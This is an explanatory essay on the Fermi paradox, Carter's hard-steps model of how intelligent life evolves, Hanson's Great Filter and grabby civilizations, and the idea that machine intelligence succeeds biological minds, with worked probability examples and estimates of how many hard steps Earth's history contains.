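# Grabby aliens, hard steps and the idea that biological intelligence is a stage on the way to machine intelligence

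## Three claims about intelligence in the universe

The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between how much time other technological species have had to reach Earth and the lack of any sign that one ever did. The Milky Way is old enough for a spacefaring species to have crossed it thousands of times. Three claims about intelligence have developed around this mismatch. The first is that intelligent life may need several improbable steps, so few planets ever produce it. The second is that expanding civilizations may set a deadline for all others to emerge. The third is that biological minds may soon give way to machines. Different people made these claims for different reasons, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

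Over lunch at Los Alamos, most likely in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The group had been talking about something else, but his three companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones collected letters from all three in *Where Is Everybody?*, a Los Alamos report of 1985. On the walk to lunch, they had joked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon in which little green men steal the city's trash cans. York remembered Fermi estimating how common Earth-like planets, life and high technology should be, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled him suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might die too soon, but warned Jones that he was hazy about this part.

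The argument named after Fermi is mostly the work of others. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a migrating civilization would fill the galaxy in a few million years, and concluded from the lack of settlers in the Solar System that there are no extraterrestrials. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing, who also wrote in 1975, with first spelling out the paradox behind Fermi's question.

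The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship at a tenth of the speed of light crosses it in a million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, which is long enough for 4,500 crossings, as Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the traces that alien technology might leave. Settling the galaxy would take longer than crossing it, but still little time compared with the Earth's age. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) imagines probes that land, mine raw materials and build copies of themselves. They would reach every planet in a couple of million years at a tenth of light speed, or in perhaps twenty million at a hundredth. Earth also seems to be relatively young. Crawford puts the average age of the galaxy's rocky planets at about 7 billion years. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did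 here, the typical technological species is about 2.5 billion years ahead of humanity.

"We see nobody" combines two observations. Radio searches have picked up no signal from other stars, and nobody has settled the Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, distinguish the two and note that most people who search for signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have covered so little of the search space. Vidal and colleagues call Hart's conclusion flawed on similar grounds. Limited searching is a fair explanation for the lack of signals, and for our not having found small probes, which could sit unnoticed among the asteroids, but it does much less to explain the lack of large-scale settlement. Crawford observes that if another species had taken over the Earth, humans would not be here with their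 evolutionary history intact. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, adds that astronomers would have noticed if somebody had rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart.

Crawford thinks only two explanations are left, that technological species have been very rare or that they are deliberately hiding from us (the "zoo hypothesis"). He has doubts about the second, since many independent civilizations would all have to follow the same rule. Others think civilizations are short-lived. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) estimates that several civilizations could share the galaxy without ever finding one another if each lasts between roughly 5,000 and 100,000 years. That works only if almost none of them lasts longer because, as Bostrom points out, a single civilization that survives and spreads is enough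 to fill the galaxy.

### Where the claims come from

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter supposed that a scientific civilization requires a number of intermediate steps, some so unlikely that most planets run out of time. A step is now called a *hard step* if intelligent life requires it and its average waiting time is much longer than the planet's *habitable window*, the period during which the planet can support the life in question. An *easy step* has a short average wait. Carter thought there had been one or two hard steps, and later writers have mostly proposed more. He concluded that civilizations like ours are probably exceedingly rare, even if planets as favourable as Earth are common.

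The deadline claim is much more recent. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish two kinds of civilization. A *grabby civilization* expands steadily, visibly changes the space it holds, and prevents civilizations like ours from arising there. A *quiet civilization* does not expand far, does not last, or leaves no easily seen trace. If grabby civilizations exist, one will eventually reach every region of space, and a species that has not evolved there by then never will. Hanson and colleagues use this deadline to explain why humans, by their calculation, have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history.

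The claim about machines comes from the historian of science Steven Dick (2003). *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* proposes that most intelligence in the universe may already be artificial, because culture changes minds far faster than biology does. *Machine intelligence* here means intelligence that runs on manufactured hardware instead of evolved nervous systems, and *succession* means its replacement of biological minds as the main form of intelligence.

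### Selection effects

All these arguments start from what humans can observe from a planet where intelligent life arose. A *selection effect* is a distortion in what we observe that occurs because only some situations contain observers. Carter introduced the idea with an example about a barn.

Wheat is disappearing from a barn. Either mice or rats could be eating it, and the two theories start out equally plausible. An investigator sets a trap and catches a mouse. Suppose (the numbers are not Carter's) that nine in ten of the animals are mice if the mouse theory is right, and one in ten if the rat theory is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.9 to 0.1, so the odds on the mouse theory go from even to nine to one. But if the trap is too small to hold a rat, the first catch will be a mouse on either theory, as long as the barn has a few mice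 in it. The ratio is then one to one, so the odds stay even and the catch is not evidence for either theory.

The existence of life on Earth does not favour the theory that life arises on a good share of habitable planets over the theory that it almost never does. The first planet that any living observer examines is its own, and that planet has life on it whichever theory is true. Bostrom makes the same point about intelligence. Even if it arises on only one planet in a million billion, a large enough universe will contain a few such planets, and everyone who wonders how common intelligence is will live on one of them.

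*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports the astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire's objection to Carter's treatment. Whitmire holds that a fact can still count as evidence when everybody already knows it. He argues that before life began, the Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its kind, so what happened next is a fair sample of what happens on such planets. That would be right if somebody had picked out the young Earth in advance and waited, but people study the Earth because they evolved on it. A similar planet where life never began would not have entered the sample, so Carter's treatment looks sounder.

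The selection effect does not rule out all evidence, though. If astronomers chose a second planet without knowing whether it was inhabited and found life there, that would be evidence that life is common. The date at which humans appeared may also be informative, even though the fact that they appeared is not, and Carter based his argument for hard steps on that date.

### The Great Filter

Hanson's 1998 essay turned the empty sky into a statement about probability. The *Great Filter* is whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to become a civilization that visibly fills space. Hanson broke the path into nine steps and warned that the list was not complete:

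1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals in it
2. something that can reproduce, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life, the prokaryotes, whose cells have no nucleus
4. complex single-celled life, whose cells do
5. sex
6. life with many cells
7. animals that have big brains and use tools
8. the stage humanity has reached now
9. an explosion of colonization

The ninth step is the birth of what the 2021 paper calls a grabby civilization. Hanson counts a billion trillion stars in our past universe, and none has produced a colonization wave that anyone can see. At least one of the steps must therefore be far less likely than it looks.

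The filter includes more than hard steps. It also includes *try-once steps*, which succeed or fail on a single attempt, such as whether a star forms with the right kind of planet, and any obstacles still in the future. Hanson guessed that the filter consists of about nine hard biological steps plus two try-once steps, one for getting the right planet and one for humanity avoiding self-destruction. He inferred the nine hard steps from the fossil record, and they do not match the nine items above. If the odds at each of the eleven steps averaged one in a hundred, the whole path would succeed about once in 10²² tries, which is Bostrom's figure for the number of stars in the observable universe.

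If most of the filter lies behind us, then some step in the Earth's past was extremely unlikely. The sky is empty because almost no planet gets this far, and that gives us no reason to worry about the future. If most of it lies ahead, then planets reach our stage often and something stops nearly all of them soon afterwards. Because the empty sky fixes the size of the whole filter, each past step that turns out to be easy leaves more of it for the future. Bostrom therefore hopes that probes to Mars find no trace of life. Microbes with an independent origin would show that the early steps are easy, and a fossil of something like a vertebrate would show the same for nearly all the biological steps. Hanson notes that we would learn little from the discovery if rocks had carried life from one planet to the other.

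A filter ahead of us must stop practically every civilization, and many proposed filters would not do this. Bostrom argues that asteroid impacts would not, because some civilizations would be lucky, and neither would a collapse from which the survivors recover in a few thousand years. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that nearly always ruins its discoverers. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes depopulation instead, but this has difficulty explaining the filter because one society in a million that kept its numbers up would be enough to colonize space. A filter ahead need not mean extinction, however. Travel between the stars may simply be much harder than it looks, in which case, Hanson says, humanity has a good chance of surviving but little prospect of reaching other stars soon.

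### Which claims depend on which

Carter argued for hard steps by comparing the time evolution took on Earth with the lifetime of the Sun, not by citing the lack of evidence for aliens. His claim therefore depends on biology, geology and astronomy, and it could survive the discovery of a few alien signals.

The deadline claim relies on hard steps. Hanson and colleagues take from Carter's model the rule that the chance of intelligent life by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*, where *n* on a single planet is the number of hard steps. This rule is a large part of why humans look early to them. Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard, and that the Earth took billions of years to become fit for creatures like us. On that view, intelligence arrives roughly on schedule wherever conditions allow. By Crawford's arithmetic, humanity is then a latecomer by 2.5 billion years,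 so there is no earliness for a deadline to explain. Grabby civilizations would still block everyone else if they existed, but the main reason to believe in them would be gone.

Mills and colleagues also say that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model. That seems too strong, because Hanson's filter needs an improbable step, but that step may lie in the future. Someone who was convinced that every past step was easy, and who still found the lack of visible alien civilizations surprising, would have to place the filter in the future.

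Succession is a claim about what happens after intelligence appears, so it could be true however easy or hard the earlier steps were. Dick's larger thesis, that most minds in the universe are machines, does depend on those steps, because it requires many civilizations older than ours. Dick assumes that extraterrestrials are a natural outcome of cosmic evolution. If Carter is right that intelligence is rare, most of those civilizations don't exist. Someone who accepts both Carter's conclusion and Dick's account of culture should expect machines to succeed humans on Earth and few other intelligences elsewhere.

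The grabby model applies whatever is doing the expanding, but machines still bear on the deadline claim. In 1998 Hanson expected the fastest colonists to be self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, which would make rapid expansion more plausible. Machine expansion may also be harder to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes machine industry that spreads widely without the conspicuous energy use that Hanson and colleagues assume. Such civilizations would count as quiet because they leave no easily seen trace. If they exist, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence that nobody has expanded, and searching the Solar System for artefacts would be more promising than searching other galaxies for signs of enormous energy use.

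## How hard steps fix the timing of intelligent life

### Carter's three cases

Carter's argument begins with the observation that humans appeared near the middle of the Sun's life. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun burns its hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion. Carter thought this timing needed explaining, because the two processes have "nothing directly to do with each other". Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. Evolution might have needed a million years or a million billion without changing how long the Sun lasts.

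Nobody can calculate from biology how long a planet like Earth should take, on average, to produce observers. Carter considered whether this expected time is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about equal to it, or much longer.

If intelligent life typically takes much less time to evolve than the Sun's lifetime, observers should have appeared while the Sun was young. For example, a random event with an average wait of 100 million years has less than one chance in a hundred million billion of not happening within 4 billion years. Carter rejected this case because he could think of no reason for our arrival to be so delayed.

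If the expected time for intelligent life to evolve is about equal to the Sun's lifetime, we would expect to appear about when we did. Carter objected that this requires two unrelated durations to match. Someone who knows nothing about the expected time might spread their guesses evenly over twenty powers of ten. The range from half the Sun's lifetime to twice its lifetime covers 0.6 of one power of ten, so it would get 3% of the guesses. Carter therefore set this case aside in advance, to be reconsidered only if strong evidence turned up against the other two.

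That leaves an expected time for observers to evolve that is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, so almost every planet loses its star before observers appear. The few planets that do produce observers are very lucky, and because extreme luck is rarer than moderate luck, most of them produce observers only when their star is well into its life, as the Sun is.

The second and third cases both predict roughly the date we see, so we can't use the date to choose between them. The choice depends on how unlikely the match was beforehand, which depends on whether the biological and solar timescales are independent. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends Carter by comparing the length of the Earth's year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides. Only 38 of them, or 1.3%, are close to a year. Two further comparisons bring the average to 2.6%. This is good evidence that unrelated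 timescales seldom match, but it doesn't show whether the biological and solar timescales are unrelated. Mills and colleagues cite several critics who doubt that they are, because the Earth's changing environment may have set the pace of evolution.

When Carter presented the argument, the astronomer William McCrea remarked that evolution almost seemed to be anticipating a catastrophe. Carter answered that the end of the Sun did not help cause our existence. If stars shone forever, advanced life would eventually become far more common than it is now, and most civilizations would arise much later than ours. The limited lifetimes of stars only prevent those later civilizations from arising.

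### The chance of finishing every step

Carter estimated that natural selection could have produced the present outcome tens of thousands of times sooner if it had pushed steadily towards it. He concluded that the delay came from conditions, which change erratically and determine whether a new trait is useful at the time. So he treated each step as a random event with a fixed chance per unit of time. Eyes have a short average wait because even a crude light detector helps an animal almost anywhere. Wings have a longer one because a half-formed wing is usually a burden, and freely turning wheels have apparently never evolved. Recent work still uses this approach. For example, *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) models a habitable planet that moves at random through four stages, with a set rate for each transition.

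Whether a step is hard depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. It takes 42 throws on average, and about one person in four will manage it in twelve.

If a single step has an average wait of *a*, the chance that it happens within a window *T* is 1 − e^(−*T*/*a*). This is very nearly *T*/*a* when *a* is much longer than *T*. For a window of 5.4 billion years (Gyr) and an average wait of 50 Gyr, the ratio gives 10.8% and the exact formula gives 10.2%.

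If several steps can happen in any order, the chance that they all happen is the product of their separate chances, *T*/*a*₁ × *T*/*a*₂ and so on. Carter used this version in 1983. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* argues that the true chance is lower because each step becomes possible only after the one before.

To see how much lower, imagine *n* alarm clocks that ring at random moments, all with very long average waits. Within the window, each clock is as likely to ring at one time as at another, so if they all ring, every order is equally likely. There are *n*! possible orders (that is, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and only one of them is right. It makes almost no difference if each clock starts only when the previous one rings, because a clock with a very long wait is about equally likely to ring in any given year, whenever it started. So the chance of finishing all the steps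 in sequence is approximately

*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ).

The average waits and *n*! are constants, so the chance grows with time as *T* to the power *n*. Carter pointed out that this holds even if the steps have different average waits and must happen in a fixed order.

Suppose that the window is 5.4 Gyr, about what Hanson and colleagues use for the Earth, and that there are five steps with average waits of 50 Gyr each. Then *T*/*a* is 0.108, and its fifth power is about 0.0000147. Dividing by 5! = 120 gives a chance of about 1 in 8 million. The exact calculation gives 1 in 9 million, so the approximation is close even though the waits are only about nine times the window. Under this approximation, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to produce observers.

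### Why the steps come out evenly spaced

Hanson noticed in 1998 that hard steps on a successful planet should all take about the same time, however much they differ in difficulty. He calls this result "non-intuitive" in *New Hard Steps Results*.

If all *n* hard steps happen within a planet's habitable window, their dates look like *n* points scattered at random along a line. The average waits affect only how often all the steps happen in time. A step with an average wait of 50 Gyr has a small, steady chance of happening in each million years of the window. A step with an average wait of 5,000 Gyr has a chance a hundred times smaller, but just as steady, so among planets where the step happened, the dates are spread in the same way for both.

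A loop of string shows why the steps are evenly spaced on average. Cutting a loop of length *T* at *n* + 1 random places gives *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1), because nothing distinguishes one piece from another. One cut is where the loop opens into a line, which represents the habitable window. The other *n* cuts are the steps, and the last piece is the time left after the final step. Step *r* therefore comes on average *r*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the window, which matches the formulas in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018).

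In the example with five steps, the gaps average 5.4/6, or 0.9 Gyr, and observers appear on average after 4.5 Gyr. If one of the five steps had an average wait of 5,000 Gyr instead of 50, the chance of success would fall to 1 in 800 million, but the gaps would still average 0.9 Gyr.

Hanson's 1998 illustration is a burglar with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar will almost always fail. In the rare cases when he succeeds, the first two locks take on average about 0.01 and 0.08 hours, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times harder than the fourth. Another 0.24 hours are left at the end. The third lock is neither clearly easy nor clearly hard, because its usual average time equals the one-hour limit.

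The steps are evenly spaced only on average. In the 2007 paper, Carter warns that the scatter in the dates is at least about as large as the gaps. For five steps in 5.4 Gyr, the shortest of the six gaps is typically about 0.15 Gyr and the longest about 2.2 Gyr. Exactly regular intervals would be unlikely under this model, so a moderately uneven record is not evidence against it.

The time left at the end is one of the gaps, so it can be used to estimate how many hard steps there were. A planet probably had one hard step if observers appear with half its habitable window left, and around nine if they appear with a tenth left. Carter used this reasoning to estimate one or two steps from the Sun's remaining life. Later writers prefer larger numbers because they expect the Earth to become uninhabitable much sooner.

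### Other kinds of step

Real histories include more than hard steps, but most additions leave the rule intact. Easy steps still take about their usual time, as the burglar's first two locks did. If they take *E* in total, the average gap between hard steps is (*T* − *E*)/(*n* + 1) and the chance grows as (*T* − *E*)ⁿ. A fixed delay, such as the time a planet needs to cool, has the same effect. The exponent is still *n*, but it applies to a shorter window, so increasing *T* raises the chance by a larger factor. With five hard steps and 1 Gyr of delay, going from 5.4 to 10.8 Gyr multiplies the chance by 55, compared with 32 without the delay, because all the extra time goes to the hard steps.

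Hanson (2020), in *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?*, contrasts try-once steps with "try-try" steps, which a planet can keep attempting for as long as it stays habitable. A try-once step multiplies the chance of success by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. It also doesn't affect the dates, so a planet's history could look the same with or without a one-in-a-billion try-once step. The delay and the try-once step can occur together. Hanson and colleagues give the example of a planet where life dies out unless it learns to regulate the climate within its first billion years or so. If the hard steps can continue in the meantime, this amounts to adding one try-once step.

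The table starts from five steps of 50 Gyr each in a window of 5.4 Gyr and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Chance of success | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 million | 0.90 Gyr |
| A sixth hard step, also of 50 Gyr | 1 in 450 million | 0.77 Gyr |
| Easy steps or delays that take 1 Gyr in all | 1 in 23 million | 0.73 Gyr |
| A try-once step with a chance of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.90 Gyr |

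Some steps need several things to come together, and these raise the exponent by more than one. Hanson and colleagues imagine that intelligence requires a species with the right eye, hand, leg and stomach. Evolution slowly adds new types of each part, and each new species gets one type of each. The chance that the right type of a given part is available grows in proportion to time, so the chance that all four are available grows as time to the fourth power. The step therefore adds four to the exponent, and on a successful planet it takes about as long as four ordinary hard steps. If the chance of completing each step grows as some power of time, the exponent for the whole sequence is the sum of those powers. The power is zero for a try-once step and one for an ordinary hard step.

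An exponent of six could mean six separate breakthroughs or two breakthroughs of three parts each, so the exponent alone does not determine which list of events it matches.

The rule also holds if planets differ from one another. A planet with more living matter makes more attempts per year, so its waits are shorter, but that changes only the constant in front of *T*ⁿ. The rule holds, too, if evolution could have taken other routes. If there are many possible paths to intelligence, each with five hard steps, the total chance is a sum of terms that all grow as *T*⁵, so it also grows as *T*⁵. The statistician David Aldous proved a more general version, in which paths branch like a tree and the process that happens first at each fork determines which branch is taken. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) concludes that the objection from branching "has no force",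 though it calls the wider theory of the Great Filter highly speculative and describes many other objections to it.

### The same mathematics in cancer

We can't observe enough planets to test the power law, but records of cancer in millions of people offer a similar test. In 1953 the researcher Carl Nordling suggested that a cell becomes cancerous only after seven successive mutations. A cell corresponds to a planet, a mutation to a hard step, and a human life to the habitable window. Each cell is extremely unlikely to acquire all the mutations within a lifetime, but Hanson and colleagues point out that a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

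If the chance that a cell has completed *k* changes grows as age to the power *k*, the rate of new cases grows as age to the power *k* − 1. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives this rate as the number of cells, times the rate of each mutation, times age to the power *k* − 1, divided by (*k* − 1)!. Adding up this rate over a lifetime gives the hard-steps formula multiplied by the number of cells.

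Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, tested the idea on deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales, counting the same organ in men and women as two types. They plotted the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age, so that a power law would be a straight line with a slope equal to the exponent. For nine types, including cancers of the stomach, colon and pancreas, the points fell close to a straight line, with slopes between 4.97 and 6.48, which fits six or seven changes.

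The other eight types did not fit well. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes whose strength varies, such as hormones, which change over a lifetime, and smoking, which had become more common. Such an explanation could account for almost any poor fit, but they were able to check it for lung cancer. The shortfall among old people disappeared when they followed people born in the same years, because the older generations had smoked less.

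They were cautious about the number seven. A process with fewer stages would give the same curve if one of its rates rose with age. Strokes and stomach ulcers also become more common with age in a similar way, though it is hard to believe that they and cancer all have the same kind of cause. Three years later, in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1957) proposed a theory with only two stages.

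Recent data also suggest that an exponent measured over a mixed population need not be one less than the number of steps in any single cell. Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, found that people who had already had cancer in one kidney developed it in the other at a constant rate for decades, when a steady accumulation of mutations should have made the rate rise. They propose that each person's risk climbs and then levels off, at an age that varies from person to person. A population of such people can still produce a power law. When they fitted this model to pancreatic cancer in women, 7, 10 and 13 changes all fitted about equally well.

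Cancer shows that a chain of rare events can produce a power law in a biological system, at least over a range of ages. It is weaker support for hard steps in the history of life than the shared formula suggests. Cancer researchers can count the people who stay healthy as well as those who fall ill, so they can measure how the rate changes with age. Astronomers know of only one planet with observers and have no failures to count, so they have to assume the power law and then use it to interpret the dates.

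### Why the dates don't reveal how hard a step was

Since the average waits cancel out of the spacing, we can learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from how long it took. Suppose a planet needed just one step, had 5.4 Gyr to complete it, and took 0.9 Gyr. That timing is about 150 times less likely if the average wait was 0.1 Gyr than if it was 5,000 Gyr. An average wait of 1 Gyr fits about twice as well as 5,000 Gyr, and 50 Gyr fits only 4% better. Waits longer than 50 Gyr all fit almost equally well. The dates can therefore rule out very easy steps, but they can't distinguish a moderately hard step from one that succeeds on a single planet in the observable universe.

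Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, found the same asymmetry when they worked backwards from the fossil record to the average waits. Their conclusion that intelligence is rare therefore depends heavily on what they assumed before looking at the dates. They allowed average waits of up to 10 billion Gyr and treated every power of ten as equally plausible. With three steps, these assumptions give a more than 99% probability that planets like ours have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Capping the waits at 40 Gyr would leave a 10% probability that the chance is better than one in ten. They think a cap that low is unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how these steps happened. That may be right, but it is a judgement about biology that the dates neither support nor contradict.

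The same reasoning weakens the common view that life's early appearance on Earth shows that it starts easily. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) notes that the oldest fossils are about 3.7 Gyr old and that the Earth's biosphere has perhaps 0.9 Gyr left. If observers always need 3.7 Gyr to evolve once life has begun, life had to start at least 2.8 Gyr ago for them to appear before the biosphere ends, so an early start is not very surprising. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) calls the timing "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

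Some information survives, as the title of the 2025 paper suggests, because the wait for life and the wait for intelligence can be estimated together. A very early start favours a short wait for life, but it does not easily exclude an enormously long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that excluding it would take evidence that life began within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. For complex cells, even fossils 3 billion years old would not rule out an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years.

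A second, independent occurrence of a step would be much stronger evidence that it isn't hard than an earlier date for the first occurrence. A step that takes a million Gyr on average could still have happened once by luck on a planet with observers, because they could not exist without it, but their existence does not require it to happen twice. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times on Earth, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that it cannot have been an astronomically hard step, whenever it first appeared.

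## Counting the hard steps in Earth's history

Counting the hard steps first requires deciding which events in the history of life might have been hard. Fossils don't show how improbable an event was, so writers since Carter have looked for indirect signs.

### Choosing the candidates

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed three tests for a hard step in 1986, which Mills and colleagues describe. The step must be necessary for intelligent life, must have happened only once, and must involve many genes. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, so they don't qualify. Barrow and Tipler included the third test because a trait can look unique if other lineages had it and lost it. They thought a trait built from many genes would rarely disappear without leaving traces in later descendants, but a lineage that died out entirely has no descendants to examine.

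Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson added that the steps should be spread roughly evenly through time, as the model predicts. This is a weak test, because the model also predicts a lot of scatter.

Manasvi Lingam and Abraham Loeb, in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, propose five steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The table compares their list with three others. Mills and colleagues merge overlapping entries, which reduces Barrow and Tipler's original ten steps to nine.

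| Candidate | Carter, 1983 | Barrow and Tipler, 1986 | Carter, 2007 | Lingam and Loeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life or the genetic code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | | yes | yes | yes |
| Complex cells | | yes | yes | yes |
| Sex | | | yes | |
| Animals | | | yes | yes |
| Humans | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Others | | fermentation, use of oxygen for energy, a forerunner of the eye, chordates (the group that includes vertebrates), internal skeletons | | |

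Watson started from the "major transitions" of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, which are changes in how living things store and pass on information. Replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code appeared too close together for all three to be hard, so he treated the origin of simple cells as one step. Lingam and Loeb say he counted five steps in total, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give four as his best fit.

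Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a separate event. Carter's 2007 list includes sex as its own step, about 1.2 Gyr ago. But the last common ancestor of all living complex cells already reproduced sexually, so Mills and colleagues treat sex as part of the origin of complex cells. Animals are a doubtful step because multicellular life evolved dozens of times, and complex multicellular life evolved in six separate groups. The origin of animals is a one-time event only if animals are counted separately from plants, fungi and the other groups.

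Lingam and Loeb date their five steps to 3.7, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.8 Gyr ago and the present. In a window that opened 4.5 Gyr ago and will close in 1 Gyr, all six gaps are between 0.8 and 1.0 Gyr. This even spacing supports the hard-steps model less than it seems to, because they chose the list by looking for important events about 0.9 Gyr apart. Estimates for the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis run from 3.8 to 1.9 Gyr ago, and they took a date near the middle.

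The fit is also much better than the model predicts. If five events fell at random in a window of 5.5 Gyr, all six gaps would be 0.8 Gyr or longer only about once in 30,000 trials. Such regularity is better evidence of how the list was put together than of whether the steps were hard. Lingam and Loeb also tested a six-step list that includes the colonization of land. It fits about as well as a five-step list based on the major transitions, so we can't tell from the dates alone which list is right.

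### Why Carter's count rose

The number of hard steps is roughly the time elapsed divided by the habitable time Earth has left, so it can be estimated without identifying the steps. In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran out of hydrogen, about 5 Gyr from now. Earth is nearly 5 Gyr old, so this gave about one hard step, though he allowed for two. He suggested the genetic code and the last advance in brain development.

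Later climate models had cut the estimated time left to about 1 Gyr by 2007. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, which heats the Earth and speeds up the weathering of rock. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, and eventually plants will not have enough. With 1 Gyr left, 5 divided by 1 is 5, and Carter put the likely range at four to eight steps. He then compared this with a list by the palaeobiologist William Schopf, whose steps are about 0.8 Gyr apart on average. He settled on five steps if all of our evolution happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here, which he thought very plausible.

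Lingam and Loeb calculate that the best estimate would fall again, to about 2.25 steps, if the Earth stays habitable for another 2 Gyr. The earlier of two steps would then have come about 2.2 Gyr ago, close to when oxygen first built up in the air, and the origin of life would probably not be a hard step.

If the origin of life was a hard step that took 0.8 billion years, the longer window gives about seven steps. Humans would then be the fifth or sixth, with one or two still to come. Lingam and Loeb consider superintelligent AI as a candidate for a remaining step but doubt it, because it would arrive within about a million years of humans, whereas the steps are usually about a billion years apart.

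### Two dates, two answers

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from two gaps in Earth's history. They use a window of 5.4 billion years, in which *e* hard steps should leave gaps of 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years on average.

- Complex life has about 1.1 Gyr left. Setting 5.4/(*e* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives *e* = 3.9.
- Life appeared about 0.4 Gyr after the Earth became habitable. Setting 5.4/(*e* + 1) equal to 0.4 gives *e* = 12.5.

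Life could have taken from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years to appear on Earth, which gives between 5.7 and 26 hard steps. Hanson and colleagues suggest a middle estimate of at least 6.

Chance could easily produce this disagreement. The calculation treats each gap as exactly average, but gaps vary widely. With six steps, the average gap would be 0.77 Gyr. The first gap would be 0.4 Gyr or shorter 37% of the time, and the last would be 1.1 Gyr or longer 25% of the time. Both would happen in about one case in nine.

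Using the two gaps together is better. The pair is most probable with seven hard steps, and at least half that probable with any number from 3 to 13. This range is wide, so the dates only weakly constrain the number of steps. It is close to the range of 3 to 12 that Hanson and colleagues use for the exponent in their model of grabby civilizations.

If the origin of life was an easy step, the 0.4 Gyr gap before it is roughly how long that step takes and is not evidence about the number of hard steps. The count then depends on the 1.1 Gyr gap still to come. Subtracting the 0.4 Gyr from the window leaves 5.0 Gyr, which gives about 3.5 hard steps after the origin of life.

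Hanson and colleagues suspect instead that some hard steps happened before the Earth existed and that life arrived from elsewhere, because even the simplest known organisms are enormously complex. Those steps would raise the exponent, but we could not infer them from the dates of events in Earth's history.

### Estimating how long each step takes

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the list of steps in advance and estimated the average waits from the dates. Their main calculation assumes that the Earth became habitable 4.2 Gyr ago and will stay habitable for a total of 5.2 Gyr. Life appears 3.8 Gyr ago, complex cells 1.8 Gyr ago, sex 1.2 Gyr ago and intelligence at the present.

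They allowed average waits from the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria up to 10 billion Gyr. No one could observe a history in which a step came too late, so they divided the probability of the observed dates by the chance that all the steps finish in time. Without this correction, they would have found it almost certain that every step has an average wait of less than 100 Gyr.

The table shows how the dates changed their probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of completing all the steps, and their probability that the chance is worse than 1 in 10²⁴. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars.

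| Steps included | Better than 1 in 100: before → after | Worse than 1 in 10²⁴: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 6% → 32% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 16% → 70% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 29% → 89% |

The dates make a large difference because they nearly rule out short waits for every step on the list. If every wait is long, the chance of intelligence evolving is the product of several small chances. We can't use the dates to distinguish one long wait from another, so the size of that product depends on the longest wait we assumed was possible before looking at them. The evidence that intelligence is uncommon is therefore much stronger than the evidence that we are alone in the observable universe.

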